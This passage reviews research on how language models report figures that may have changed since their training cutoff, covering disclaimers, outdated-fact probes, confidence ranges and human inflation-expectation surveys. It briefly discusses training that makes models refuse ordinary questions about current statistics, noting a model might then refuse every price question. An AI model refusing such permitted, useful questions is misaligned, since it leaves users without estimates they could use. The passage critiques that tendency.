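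Qian and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's knowledge of these facts ends in the third quarter of 2024. GPT-5 disclaimed all 231 controlled facts from after that point. Of the facts from after each model's own measured end point, GPT-4o disclaimed 97%, DeepSeek-V3.2 96%, and Llama-3.3-70B 78%.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know the figures for another seven quarters, until early 2023. Its knowledge of news, as measured by LLMLagBench, first dropped then too, so it may be claiming to know figures from any period whose news it knows. The measured length of this delay depends on the threshold used. With a looser threshold, GPT-4o's delay grows from one quarter to six.

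GPT-5 did well here, but the test makes disclaiming easy because each question names a month and half of the answer options are disclaimers. Someone who asks "What is the inflation rate?" gives the model no month and no options. The plain questions in the Vietnamese test also lacked such help, and GPT-5.5 answered every one with only the old province and no warning.

A disclaimer is also a weak sign of whether the number that comes with it is right. Of the values that GPT-5 gave while saying it didn't know them, 75% of those from before its knowledge cutoff were right, compared with 33% of those from after it.

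In another version of the test, the model had to predict each value and state whether it already knew the outcome. Qian and colleagues added a past date to the prompt, such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" for the June 2023 inflation rate. The share of outcomes that GPT-5 claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76% to 75%). Llama-3.3-70B's share fell from 63% to zero, also with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 37% to 46%.

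GPT-5 was following the instruction, since "I do not know the outcome" is the correct reply on the pretended date. But the date changed only what the model claimed to know, and it could still answer the questions. If today's date has a similar effect, adding it to a prompt could lead a model to warn that its rent figure is old without adjusting the figure. Qian and colleagues used only past dates, so nobody has tested this on their questions.

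### What developers train models to say

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its post-training. In LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 4B refused 13% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, also made by Google, refused 99%.

More capable models are not necessarily better at saying that a figure may be out of date. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer outright, including some whose answers had changed since the latest of the models' cutoffs. On those questions, models that got more of the answerable questions right tended to abstain less often when they should have.

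Two models with extra training in reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than versions without it, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. That average covers all kinds of unanswerable questions, including mathematics problems with missing information. It may not apply to questions that depend on dates, since reasoning nearly eliminated outdated answers given without a caveat in the Vietnamese test once the question included a date.

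A model can also conclude that something doesn't exist because it hasn't heard of it. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to check whether academic references were genuine. Most of the models rejected too many real papers published after their training cutoff. Reminding them of the cutoff reduced these errors, but mostly because the models then declined to judge.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training examples for a model with a fictional cutoff of December 2035. When a question is about an invented event from 2030 to 2035, the preferred answer is that the model has no record of it. When the event is dated 2036 or later, the preferred answer is that it falls after the cutoff. A model needs to make the same distinction for rents, because a missing figure for 2020 is a gap in its memory, while a figure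 for 2027 is missing because that year falls after its cutoff.

Other training may teach models to withhold useful figures. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a family of open models, describes how they prepared questions for training a model to abstain. If a question asked for current statistics, policies or similar information without a clear date or version, they replaced the target answer with "I don't know". A model that followed this training too strictly would refuse to give the average rent even if it remembered last year's, which would be a good starting point for an estimate.

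### Detecting changed facts inside the model

A model may contain some information about whether a fact has changed even when its answer includes no warning. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry and colleagues looked for this information. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, asking who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned something in a given year. They compared each model's answers with dated records from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the answers into five main categories. The examples are from Llama 2.

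| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right name | Chair of the Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A name already out of date at the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A name already out of date at the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
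| Obsolete-current | Yes | The name that was right at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that matches no record | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

Across six models, 850 answers about changed facts were outdated. More than half of these (454) were stale recall, meaning the model gave a name that was already wrong at its own cutoff. Another 2,139 answers matched nobody on record, although some may be due to gaps in the records or unusual spellings.

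The team trained a linear probe for each model to detect facts that had changed since the model's training cutoff. The probe takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while processing text, at the point where the model begins its answer. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a score. Training sets the weights so that changed facts get high scores. The team tested each probe on facts left out of its training and used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have identified changed facts from the year alone.

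The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model, while methods that measure a model's confidence, its consistency or the likely correctness of its answer averaged only 0.49 to 0.56.

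A model's confidence does not reliably show whether an answer is out of date, because the model can give an old name with high confidence. Among the stale recall answers, 31% had higher confidence than the typical correct answer, measured by how strongly the model favored one continuation over others. A system that warns users only when a model's confidence is low would miss many stale answers.

The probe can't be reading a memory of the change, because the change happened after the training text ended. It may partly be picking up how often a fact changes. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that doesn't use the model at all:

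chance of a change = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is how many times a year the post changed hands before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. A post that changes every four years has a 39% chance of having changed after two. This rule scored 0.71 on facts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff, well above the confidence methods. The probe scored 0.91 on the same facts, so it must use information beyond past turnover.

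To show that the signal depends on the model, the team gave two models the same questions about posts whose holders had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff, which predated the change, got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the labels rather than from the models themselves.

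The probe could help decide which answers to check. In a simulation where the team could look up 20% of the answers, checking those with the highest probe scores found 63% of the outdated ones. Choosing answers by the turnover rule found 49%, and choosing those the model was least certain about found 45%.

It is unknown whether any of this applies to prices, because every answer was a name. The largest model had 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. When the team trained probes on the four original kinds of fact and tested them on 14 new kinds, such as honors and corporate structure, the average score fell to 0.79. The probes also scored 0.78 on the quarter of facts that training text mentions least often with a date, compared with 0.95 on the quarter it mentions most often with one.

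There is also no evidence that models use this signal when they answer. Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction in the hidden states that separates stale recall from correct answers, and none of 300 Llama 2 answers changed. They conclude that the models store the information without using it. But they removed a different direction from the one the probe reads, so the experiment doesn't show whether models use the probe's signal.

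### Predicting how soon an answer will change

For most prices and statistics, a model only has to recognize that the question is about something that changes to warn that its figure may be out of date, even if it can't detect a particular change.

Models are fairly good at recognizing that an answer may change over time when asked directly. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, collected 4,757 questions, most of them from users of an AI assistant, and asked 12 models whether each answer would stay the same. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random answers. A much smaller model that they trained for the task scored 0.91.

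The models' uncertainty when answering was only weakly related to whether the answer could change, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) had also found that models' confidence differs between changeable and fixed facts. GPT-4o did act on the difference when it could search the web, and whether an answer could change predicted its searches about twice as well as any measure of uncertainty did. If recognizing that an answer could change also triggered a warning when search is off, many outdated answers would no longer be presented as current.

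Models are worse at judging how soon an answer will change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never". The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of the questions and came within one class for 79%. A language model produced the reference labels, and human raters agreed with only 76% of those they checked, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable.

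Gemma did worse when circumstances altered the rate of change. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, may change within hours during the Games and then stay the same for years. When two descriptions of the circumstances called for different classes, Gemma got each right a little under half the time but both right only 15% of the time. That figure would have been about 21% if its successes had been independent, so Gemma apparently tends to stick to one class.

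For numbers, the likely size of a change is more useful than the time until it happens. Piryani and colleagues suggest that the US inflation rate may need more frequent updates during economic instability, but the official figure comes out monthly in any case, and instability affects how far it moves. By the turnover rule above, a monthly statistic is almost certain to have changed within a year of the cutoff, so a warning that it "may have changed" is always true but adds very little. An estimate such as "probably 3% to 8% higher by now" is much more useful.

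### Wrong memories and missing ones

A model can state that it doesn't remember a figure, but nothing obvious would prompt it to add a warning when it remembers one wrongly. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) compared how these two failures relate to forecast quality. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whether they remembered the outcomes of 1,300 yes-or-no questions from 2023 and 2024 on the betting site Polymarket.

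One study identified the ten past questions most similar to each question to be forecast, then tested whether a model's forecasts were worse when it had misremembered or forgotten more of those ten outcomes. Compared with recalling an outcome correctly but with some wrong details, each additional misremembered outcome was associated with a Brier score (a measure of forecast error) about 0.020 higher, and each additional forgotten outcome with one about 0.007 higher. Recalling the details correctly as well made no measurable difference.

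Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that a model that detects a gap in its knowledge forecasts better than one that confidently misremembers. This is plausible for an estimate of today's rent, because a wrong remembered value shifts the whole estimate, while a model with no remembered value may make a cautious guess.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, however. Calculating the error requires a known outcome, so the comparison seems to rest on settled questions from 2023 and 2024, whose answers the models could have learned in training. If so, it mostly shows that a model with wrong memories of one event also does badly on similar events. For questions still open, the researchers compared the models' probabilities with market prices. The probabilities were closer to the prices, measured by squared difference, when the models remembered similar events better, but the researchers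 don't report separate results for wrong and missing memories. They also acknowledge that gaps in the training data could cause both bad recall and bad forecasts.

### The cost of too few warnings and too many

An outdated figure without a warning can mislead a reader who has no reason to check it. A tenant who believes that the average rent is still £1,295 may reject a fair offer. An unnecessary warning does less obvious harm but can lead people to ignore a correct figure.

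*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how hedges affect whether people accept an AI system's wrong and correct answers. When the experimenters hedged all of the wrong answers and no others, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. But a real system can't identify its wrong answers this accurately. When hedges were placed according to the system's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedged answers were wrong. Acceptance of these wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the hedged answers that were correct fell from 87% to 49%.

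Taken at face value, these numbers imply that a justified hedge prevented roughly 16 acceptances of a wrong answer in every 100, while an unjustified one prevented roughly 38 acceptances of a correct answer. If both mistakes are equally harmful, hedging helps only when more than about 70% of the hedged answers are wrong, so this system's hedges did about as much good as harm. The differences for the self-hedging system were not statistically significant, and the task did not involve outdated facts. An outdated figure that leads to a bad financial decision would also justify far more warnings than one used in a pub quiz.

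General disclaimers seem to do little to make readers more cautious. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports a survey in which participants still rated AI-generated content as fairly trustworthy when it came with a disclaimer that it could be inaccurate or incomplete. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the content more. If every answer includes the same line about a training cutoff, readers will probably learn to skip it.

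Refusing to answer can also affect how people treat a system's other answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they received, and tended to make others less willing. The adviser withheld advice at random but told participants it was selective, so the experiment measured their reaction to selectivity, not to better judgment about when to give advice.

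Many of these studies treat answering and abstaining as the only options, but a model can also give the old figure with its date. The date gives the reader a reason to check the figure, and does little harm even if the figure has barely changed. Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench counts any caveat or expression of uncertainty as abstention, so it would not distinguish such an answer from a refusal. Training a model to do well on that measure could produce one that refuses every question about prices.

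## The ranges models put around their estimates

A reader who sees "£1,319 in November 2024" knows how old the figure is but still has to guess how much rents have changed since. A range such as "£1,340 to £1,530, with 90% confidence" gives the reader an estimate of the current rent. A charity that pays rent for its clients can check its budget against the upper limit, which it can't do with a warning such as "this may be out of date".

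Researchers can measure how often such ranges contain the true value. Ranges also capture partial knowledge, unlike the verbal claims discussed in the last section. A model that correctly says it doesn't know today's rent may still be able to estimate it to within 7%.

### How fast a range should widen

A random walk's typical distance from its starting value grows with the square root of time, as in the first section's example of a price that moves by 6% a month. If σ is the typical monthly change, measured in logarithms, the 90% range after h months is

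last price × e^(±1.645σ√h)

The table applies this to that price, with a last known value of 100. The last column shows the results for a forecaster who always gives the one-month range.

| Months since the last known price | Correct 90% range | Coverage of a fixed range of 91 to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 to 110 | 90% |
| 4 | 82 to 122 | 59% |
| 16 | 67 to 148 | 32% |

Rents vary less from month to month, so the main doubt is about their average growth, and an error in that adds up every year. Suppose a model starts from the correct £1,295 for October 2024 and expects growth of 5.9% and then 4.4%, as in the earlier example. If its average growth rate is typically off by 2 percentage points a year, its 90% range should be £1,326 to £1,417 after one year and £1,340 to £1,528 after two. The width roughly doubles when the time doubles. (The true averages were £1,360 and £1,411.)

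For inflation and other rates that drift back towards a usual level, the range widens at first and then levels off. If half of any deviation from that level carries over to the next year, and a typical yearly shock is 2 points, the 90% range is 3.3 points either side of the central estimate after one year, 3.7 after two, and never more than 3.8.

A model's range should have some width even at the training cutoff, because the value learned in training may be wrong. The range should be wider when today's date is unknown, because the time since the cutoff is then uncertain too.

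### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone rewards absurdly wide ranges. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, adds a penalty for width. For a range from l to u and a true value y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside the range)

Here α is the share of misses the forecaster allows, so for a 90% range α is 0.1 and each pound of a miss adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. With a true rent of £1,411, the range £1,340 to £1,530 scores 190. The narrower range £1,420 to £1,440 scores 200, because it misses by £9. A range of £1,500 to £1,560 scores 1,840, and £100 to £10,000 scores 9,900.

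The factor of 20 means forecasters score best by giving their honest range. Raising the lower limit by £1 narrows the range by £1 but adds £20 to the penalty whenever the true value is below the range. This improves the expected score only while the chance of that is under 5%, so the best range leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below it and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance that it is above.

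### Numerical questions about late 2025

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the largest test of such ranges. It gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. One question asked for the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, and the answer was 117.6 million ounces.

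Each model answered in three settings: from memory, with a short background text, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. With the search tool, every model's 90% ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was last with 61.5%.

The memory-only setting most closely resembles a user asking about a current price without search. The models' ranges in this setting were generally worse than when they had background text, in both coverage and interval score. Search helped weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than stronger ones, which suggests that the weaker models mainly lacked information.

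The background texts seem to add little information about the figures. The one for silver only explains that shortfalls occur when demand exceeds supply, and none of the three published examples contains a number. The model still has to recall the last figure and estimate the change, so the results are a reasonable guide to closed-book ranges. The table shows coverage in this setting by how much the model reasoned before answering.

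| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

More reasoning clearly helped Opus 4.5, whose interval score also improved. The differences for GPT-5.1 are small enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 did best even though its training data ends in September 2024, a year or more before the answers became known. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both had higher coverage here than with search, where they reached 74.6% and 68.0%. Reading news articles may have increased these models' confidence more than their accuracy.

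Some of the questions were easier than estimating a figure that had changed. One asked how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so some models could have recalled the answer. Another asked for the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, which the press had reported as 260 before the article collection ended. If such questions are common, coverage would be even lower on figures that nobody had yet published.

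Coverage also fell as the true values got larger. For answers between 1 and 10, most models were above 80%. For answers over 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to a poor sense of scale. The kind of quantity may matter too, since a range of 2 to 5 covers many of the plausible values for a small count, while company revenues and populations can vary much more widely. A Tokyo rent of 150,000 yen falls in the top group, but the same rent in pounds falls in a much lower one, although a model should be equally unsure of both. Asking for identical amounts in different currencies would separate the two explanations.

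The benchmark applies the interval score to logarithms so that a miss of a given percentage adds the same penalty whatever the size of the quantity. GPT-5.4's average score was 7.32, and misses by large factors must account for most of that. If the upper limit of its ranges was typically 2.7 times the lower one, the quarter of its ranges that missed were off by a factor of about 3.6 on average. Errors of that size could come from confusing thousands with millions, but not from relying on a two-year-old rent. A rent range that misses by 5% adds only about 1 to the score for that question, so the average score is a poor measure of errors caused by the passage of time.

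Models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that models can partly judge their own uncertainty. But the method itself produces part of this relationship. The error is the distance from the middle of the range to the true value, and the middle of a very wide range, such as 1 to 1,000, is far from most plausible answers. Dividing both width and error by the true value also makes both large when that value is small.

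Asking for a specific confidence level improves the ranges. When the prompt for the search setting did not mention 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Most people who ask about a price won't mention a confidence level. Models sometimes give a range without being asked for one. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 estimated 4.76 million and gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It based the lower limit on an official-style projection of decline and the upper limit on recent growth continuing. This method is sensible for a quantity that changes slowly, but without a confidence level the reader can't tell how often such ranges should contain the true value.

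### Narrow ranges without any passage of time

Models also give overly narrow ranges for quantities that don't change. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The answers are powers of ten. The 99% ranges from small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

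Asking GPT-4o mini for higher confidence barely changed how often its ranges contained the true answer, which was 63% of the time for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Epstein and colleagues explain this with a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has inferred a full distribution of possible answers, but that each response is based on a random slice of it, as if that slice were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range covers 90% of 65%, or about 59%. A 99% range covers about 64%, and coverage cannot exceed 65% at any requested confidence level.

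The numbers for GPT-4o mini roughly fit the tunnel theory, but a model that always gave a range of its usual width, whatever level was requested, would produce nearly the same pattern. Repeated answers could help distinguish the two. Under the tunnel theory, the slice moves from one answer to the next, so a researcher can ask many times and, for a 90% range, take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the model's full spread if the theory holds. This method would not correct a spread centered on an outdated price.

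They also tested conformal prediction, a correction that doesn't depend on the theory. Using 500 practice questions with known answers, the researcher measures how far each true answer lies outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer is inside. For 99% ranges, the researcher takes the fifth largest of these distances and moves both ends of every new range outward by that amount. Coverage rose to about 99%. The ranges became wider, but the interval score still fell by 54% to 62%, depending on the model, because the ranges missed far fewer answers. For 90% ranges, the score fell by 19% to 30%.

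A method that took less compute used the probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to different answers instead of the ranges it wrote. This raised coverage to between 85% and 90% at all three confidence levels, so the probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the written ranges.

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the practice questions, and questions about changed figures may not. A margin that works for prices three months after the cutoff will be too small two years after it, and if inflation is unexpectedly high or low, most price estimates will miss in the same direction. For quantities that follow a random walk, a researcher could partly correct the margin's size by working in logarithms, dividing the practice errors by the square root of the elapsed time, and multiplying the resulting margin by the square root of each new question's elapsed time, but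 nothing in the practice data would correct for unexpected inflation.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for full probability distributions instead of ranges. Its 178 closed-book questions are about statistics unlikely to appear in training text, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. It compared each model with a simple estimate from five randomly drawn records, using a score that penalizes both wrong and vague distributions. On company funding, the larger models did about as well as the five records. On salaries, their scores were 2.4 to 4.6 times worse. Across all models, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

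These results suggest that part of the shortfall in coverage on late-2025 questions is unrelated to the passage of time. A model that gives ranges that are too narrow for fixed quantities would probably also give too narrow a range for a current rent, even if it allowed correctly for two years of change.

### Ranges when the past values are in the prompt

Models can give much better ranges when they see how a series has varied. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the past monthly returns of individual shares and asked for an 80% range for the next month. These ranges contained 76.9% of the actual returns. In an earlier survey, finance executives' ranges contained only 36%, though they were forecasting the whole market rather than single shares.

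A simple rule did slightly better than GPT-4o. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns contained the next return 79.0% of the time. GPT-4o's ranges were a little narrower, averaging 23.4 percentage points against the rule's 25.5, and they missed on the high side more often (12.7%) than on the low side (10.4%). The model may have done little more than read the spread from the data. That would still be useful for estimating a current price if the model could recall enough past values to do the same from memory.

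A one-month forecast doesn't test whether ranges widen enough over longer periods. The closest measurement comes from *Morpheus-2.0* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for numerical series, not a language model. In one version, 80% ranges contained 76.9% of the true values for short forecasts and 73.8% for long ones. *Morpheus-2.0* attributes the drop to the model building long forecasts in steps and feeding its central estimate from each step into the next without the uncertainty around it. A language model could make the same mistake if it estimated the 2025 rent at £1,371 and then treated that as a known figure when estimating the 2026 rent.

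### What hidden states reveal about the spread

If a model's written ranges are too narrow, its hidden states might contain a better estimate of the uncertainty. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) prompted Llama 2 7B with series of numbers and had it generate the next number 100 times for each. They trained a probe to predict the spread of those 100 answers from the model's hidden states before it had written any digit.

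On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's answers. On real series, such as airline passenger numbers, the figure was 88.5%. It fell to 82.1% on datasets the probe had not trained on, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. The model therefore contains information about how much its answers will vary, but a probe trained on one kind of data may extract it poorly from another.

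The spread of a model's answers does not measure their error. If a model answered £1,319 a hundred times in a row, its answers would have no spread but would still be £92 below the October 2026 average. The probe would correctly predict a range of zero width. To predict the error, researchers would have to train a probe on true values from after the cutoff, much as Elbadry and colleagues trained theirs on facts that had changed.

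### A test of whether ranges widen

No published study seems to have measured how the width of a model's ranges depends on the time since its cutoff. Regrouping the QuantSightBench questions by month would not reveal much, because for GPT-5.1 they all fall 12 to 16 months after the cutoff, and the range for a random walk should widen by only about 15% over that period.

An older model such as Llama 3.1 70B would be a better subject, because its cutoff is December 2023 and nearly three years of official figures are already available to check its ranges against. A researcher could switch off search, choose a few hundred prices, wages and rates, and ask the model for a 90% range for the value of each in many different months, starting with a month before the cutoff. The width of the ranges for that first month would show the model's uncertainty about figures from its training period.

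The elapsed time should run from the effective cutoff for the kind of figure in question. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates that cutoff for financial knowledge. Its estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 is February 2025, five months before the date Anthropic gives for the end of the training data. When the estimate was repeated on resampled questions, 74% of the results fell within a month of February 2025. An error of a month or two matters little for a range two years after the cutoff, but a lot for one three months after it.

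The researcher would then compare the widths of the ranges, measured in logarithms for prices and in percentage points for rates. Leaving aside errors in the remembered value, the range for a random walk should be twice as wide 24 months after the cutoff as it is at 6 months. For a rent whose growth is uncertain, it should be up to four times as wide, and for the inflation example above, about 1.4 times. A ratio near 1 for every series would mean the model isn't adjusting for elapsed time. Comparing widths doesn't require true values, so the test could include months that haven't happened yet.

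Coverage does require true values, and the researcher should report it separately for each length of time. If ranges start too narrow but widen at the right rate, coverage will be low but roughly constant. If they don't widen, coverage will keep falling, as in the random walk table. The series should come from several countries to limit the effect of any single inflation shock.

A second version of the test would cover only the current value and vary the date given as today's in the prompt. A model might give wider ranges for a distant month when the month is named, yet give the same range for "now" whether the date in the prompt is in 2024 or 2026.

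## What surveys show about people's estimates and expectations

People also answer questions about current prices without looking them up. A tenant who last read about rents in 2024 has to estimate today's rents from an old figure, much as a model does. Economists have collected such estimates for decades, mostly about inflation, because beliefs about inflation affect wages, spending and interest rates.

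### Perceptions and expectations

Four surveys come up often in this research. The University of Michigan and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York each question US consumers every month. The Bank of England runs a quarterly Inflation Attitudes Survey of the British public. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects predictions from about 40 US forecasters each quarter.

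A perception is a person's estimate of inflation over the past year, and an expectation is their estimate for a future period. The Bank of England asks people how prices have changed over the last 12 months, and then asks about the next one, two and five years (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025, *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*).

A model asked for a current figure is answering the same question as a person asked for a perception, but its information is closer to that of a person asked for an expectation. People reporting perceptions have recently bought food, while a closed-book model has seen no prices since its cutoff. A model trained to late 2024 and asked about inflation in 2025 has roughly the information of a forecaster who predicted 2025 inflation in late 2024. Errors in perceptions reflect how well people notice and remember prices, while errors in expectations also reflect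 events that nobody could have known about at the time of the forecast.

People can be wrong about recent inflation even when the official figure is easy to find. Kumar, Coibion and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, surveyed managers of firms in New Zealand, where the central bank had targeted inflation for 25 years. The managers were generally poorly informed about recent inflation, even though setting prices was part of their job, and they did not know the central bank's objectives or who ran it. Low, steady inflation may have given them little reason to check.

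### Old information and slow averages

Mankiw and Reis (2002), in *Sticky Information versus Sticky Prices*, proposed a simple model of a population with outdated knowledge. Every three months, a randomly selected quarter of firms learn the current state of the economy and make new plans, while the rest keep their old ones. A firm updates once a year on average, but because the selection is random, about 32% of firms have information at least a year old at any time, and 10% have information at least two years old.

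These firms do not repeat old figures. A firm that last updated two years ago sets today's price at the level it then expected to be right for today, including any inflation it foresaw. In the terms used for language models, it gives a good trend estimate from an old cutoff and misses only what has happened since. (Mankiw and Reis chose the updating rate because it seemed plausible and did not estimate it from a survey.)

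Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found a way to estimate the rate from forecasts. If a share λ of forecasters keep their old information each quarter, then

average forecast = (1 − λ) × best current forecast + λ × previous average forecast

Suppose the average forecast of inflation was 2% and news raises the best forecast to 4%. With λ at 0.55, the average rises only to 2.9%. This revision of 0.9 points leaves an error of 1.1 points, about 1.2 times the revision. In general the ratio of error to revision is λ/(1 − λ), and a regression of errors on revisions estimates it.

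For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, the coefficient was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. That implies a λ of about 0.55, or an update every six to seven months. Given the standard error, the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2, which would put λ between 0.2 and 0.7.

Taken literally, though, the model can't be right about professionals. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, report that only 5% of forecasters left their forecast for this measure of inflation unchanged in a typical quarter, far fewer than the model's 55%. Coibion and Gorodnichenko offer a second reading that gives the same equation. In this reading, everyone updates all the time but sees only noisy signs of where inflation is heading, and so gives new information less than half the weight it would deserve if it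 were exact.

A third possibility is that forecasters revise their published forecasts less than their actual beliefs, because clients dislike forecasts that change every quarter. This would produce the same equation. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found qualitatively similar results for consumers, who have no clients, and for expectations inferred from financial markets.

People also update their forecasts faster when the economy is volatile or when big events make them look for new information. The estimated rigidity of US forecasts fell through the volatile 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983–84, and rose again as the economy calmed down. It also fell during recessions, and there was little sign of it just after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

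### Why individuals can overreact while the average lags

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on 22 series of professional forecasts, first for the average forecast and then for individual forecasters. The coefficient for the average forecast was positive (underreaction) in 17 series, and the coefficient for individuals was negative (overreaction) in 14. The table shows five of the series.

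| Forecast | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Both results can hold if forecasters see different information. Suppose every forecaster starts with an estimate of 2% for next year's inflation, then receives a private hint, unreliable enough that they should move only 30% of the way towards it. Forecasters who overreact by half, which is close to what Bordalo and colleagues estimate, would move 45% of the way.

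If inflation turns out to be 4%, the errors in the hints cancel and the average hint is 4%. The average forecast rises only to 2.9%, which is 1.1 points too low. But a forecaster whose hint was 8% goes to 4.7%, when 3.8% would have been sensible. Over many such years, the coefficient would be about 1.2 for the average and −0.33 for individuals. Each person overreacts to their own hint and doesn't see the others, which together would have shown the correct rate.

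Individuals do not overreact in every series. For GDP price inflation, where the average forecast adjusts most slowly, the individual coefficient is not clearly different from zero, and for unemployment and short-term interest rates individuals underreact as well. Random noise in a person's forecasts can also push the coefficient below zero, but individuals still overreacted when Bordalo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another. Fuhrer, however, finds that individuals in the Michigan survey and in the US and European surveys of professionals significantly underreact, and that their answers drift towards a long-run average or some other familiar number.

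Timing may explain part of the dispute. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that after the main shocks behind booms and recessions, expectations respond too little at first and too much later. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, suggests that this is because, after a shock, the average forecaster expects national income to stay about where it is. If income then falls for a year and recovers, a no-change forecast misses the first part of the fall and later the recovery.

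### Forecasting a series with nothing else to go on

In surveys, researchers don't know what each person has seen or what the right answer would have been. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Overreaction in Expectations* by running an experiment. They recruited 207 people online, showed each of them 40 past values of an artificial series, and asked for forecasts over another 40 rounds, paying more for accurate ones. Gao and colleagues later copied this experiment for Qwen3-32B.

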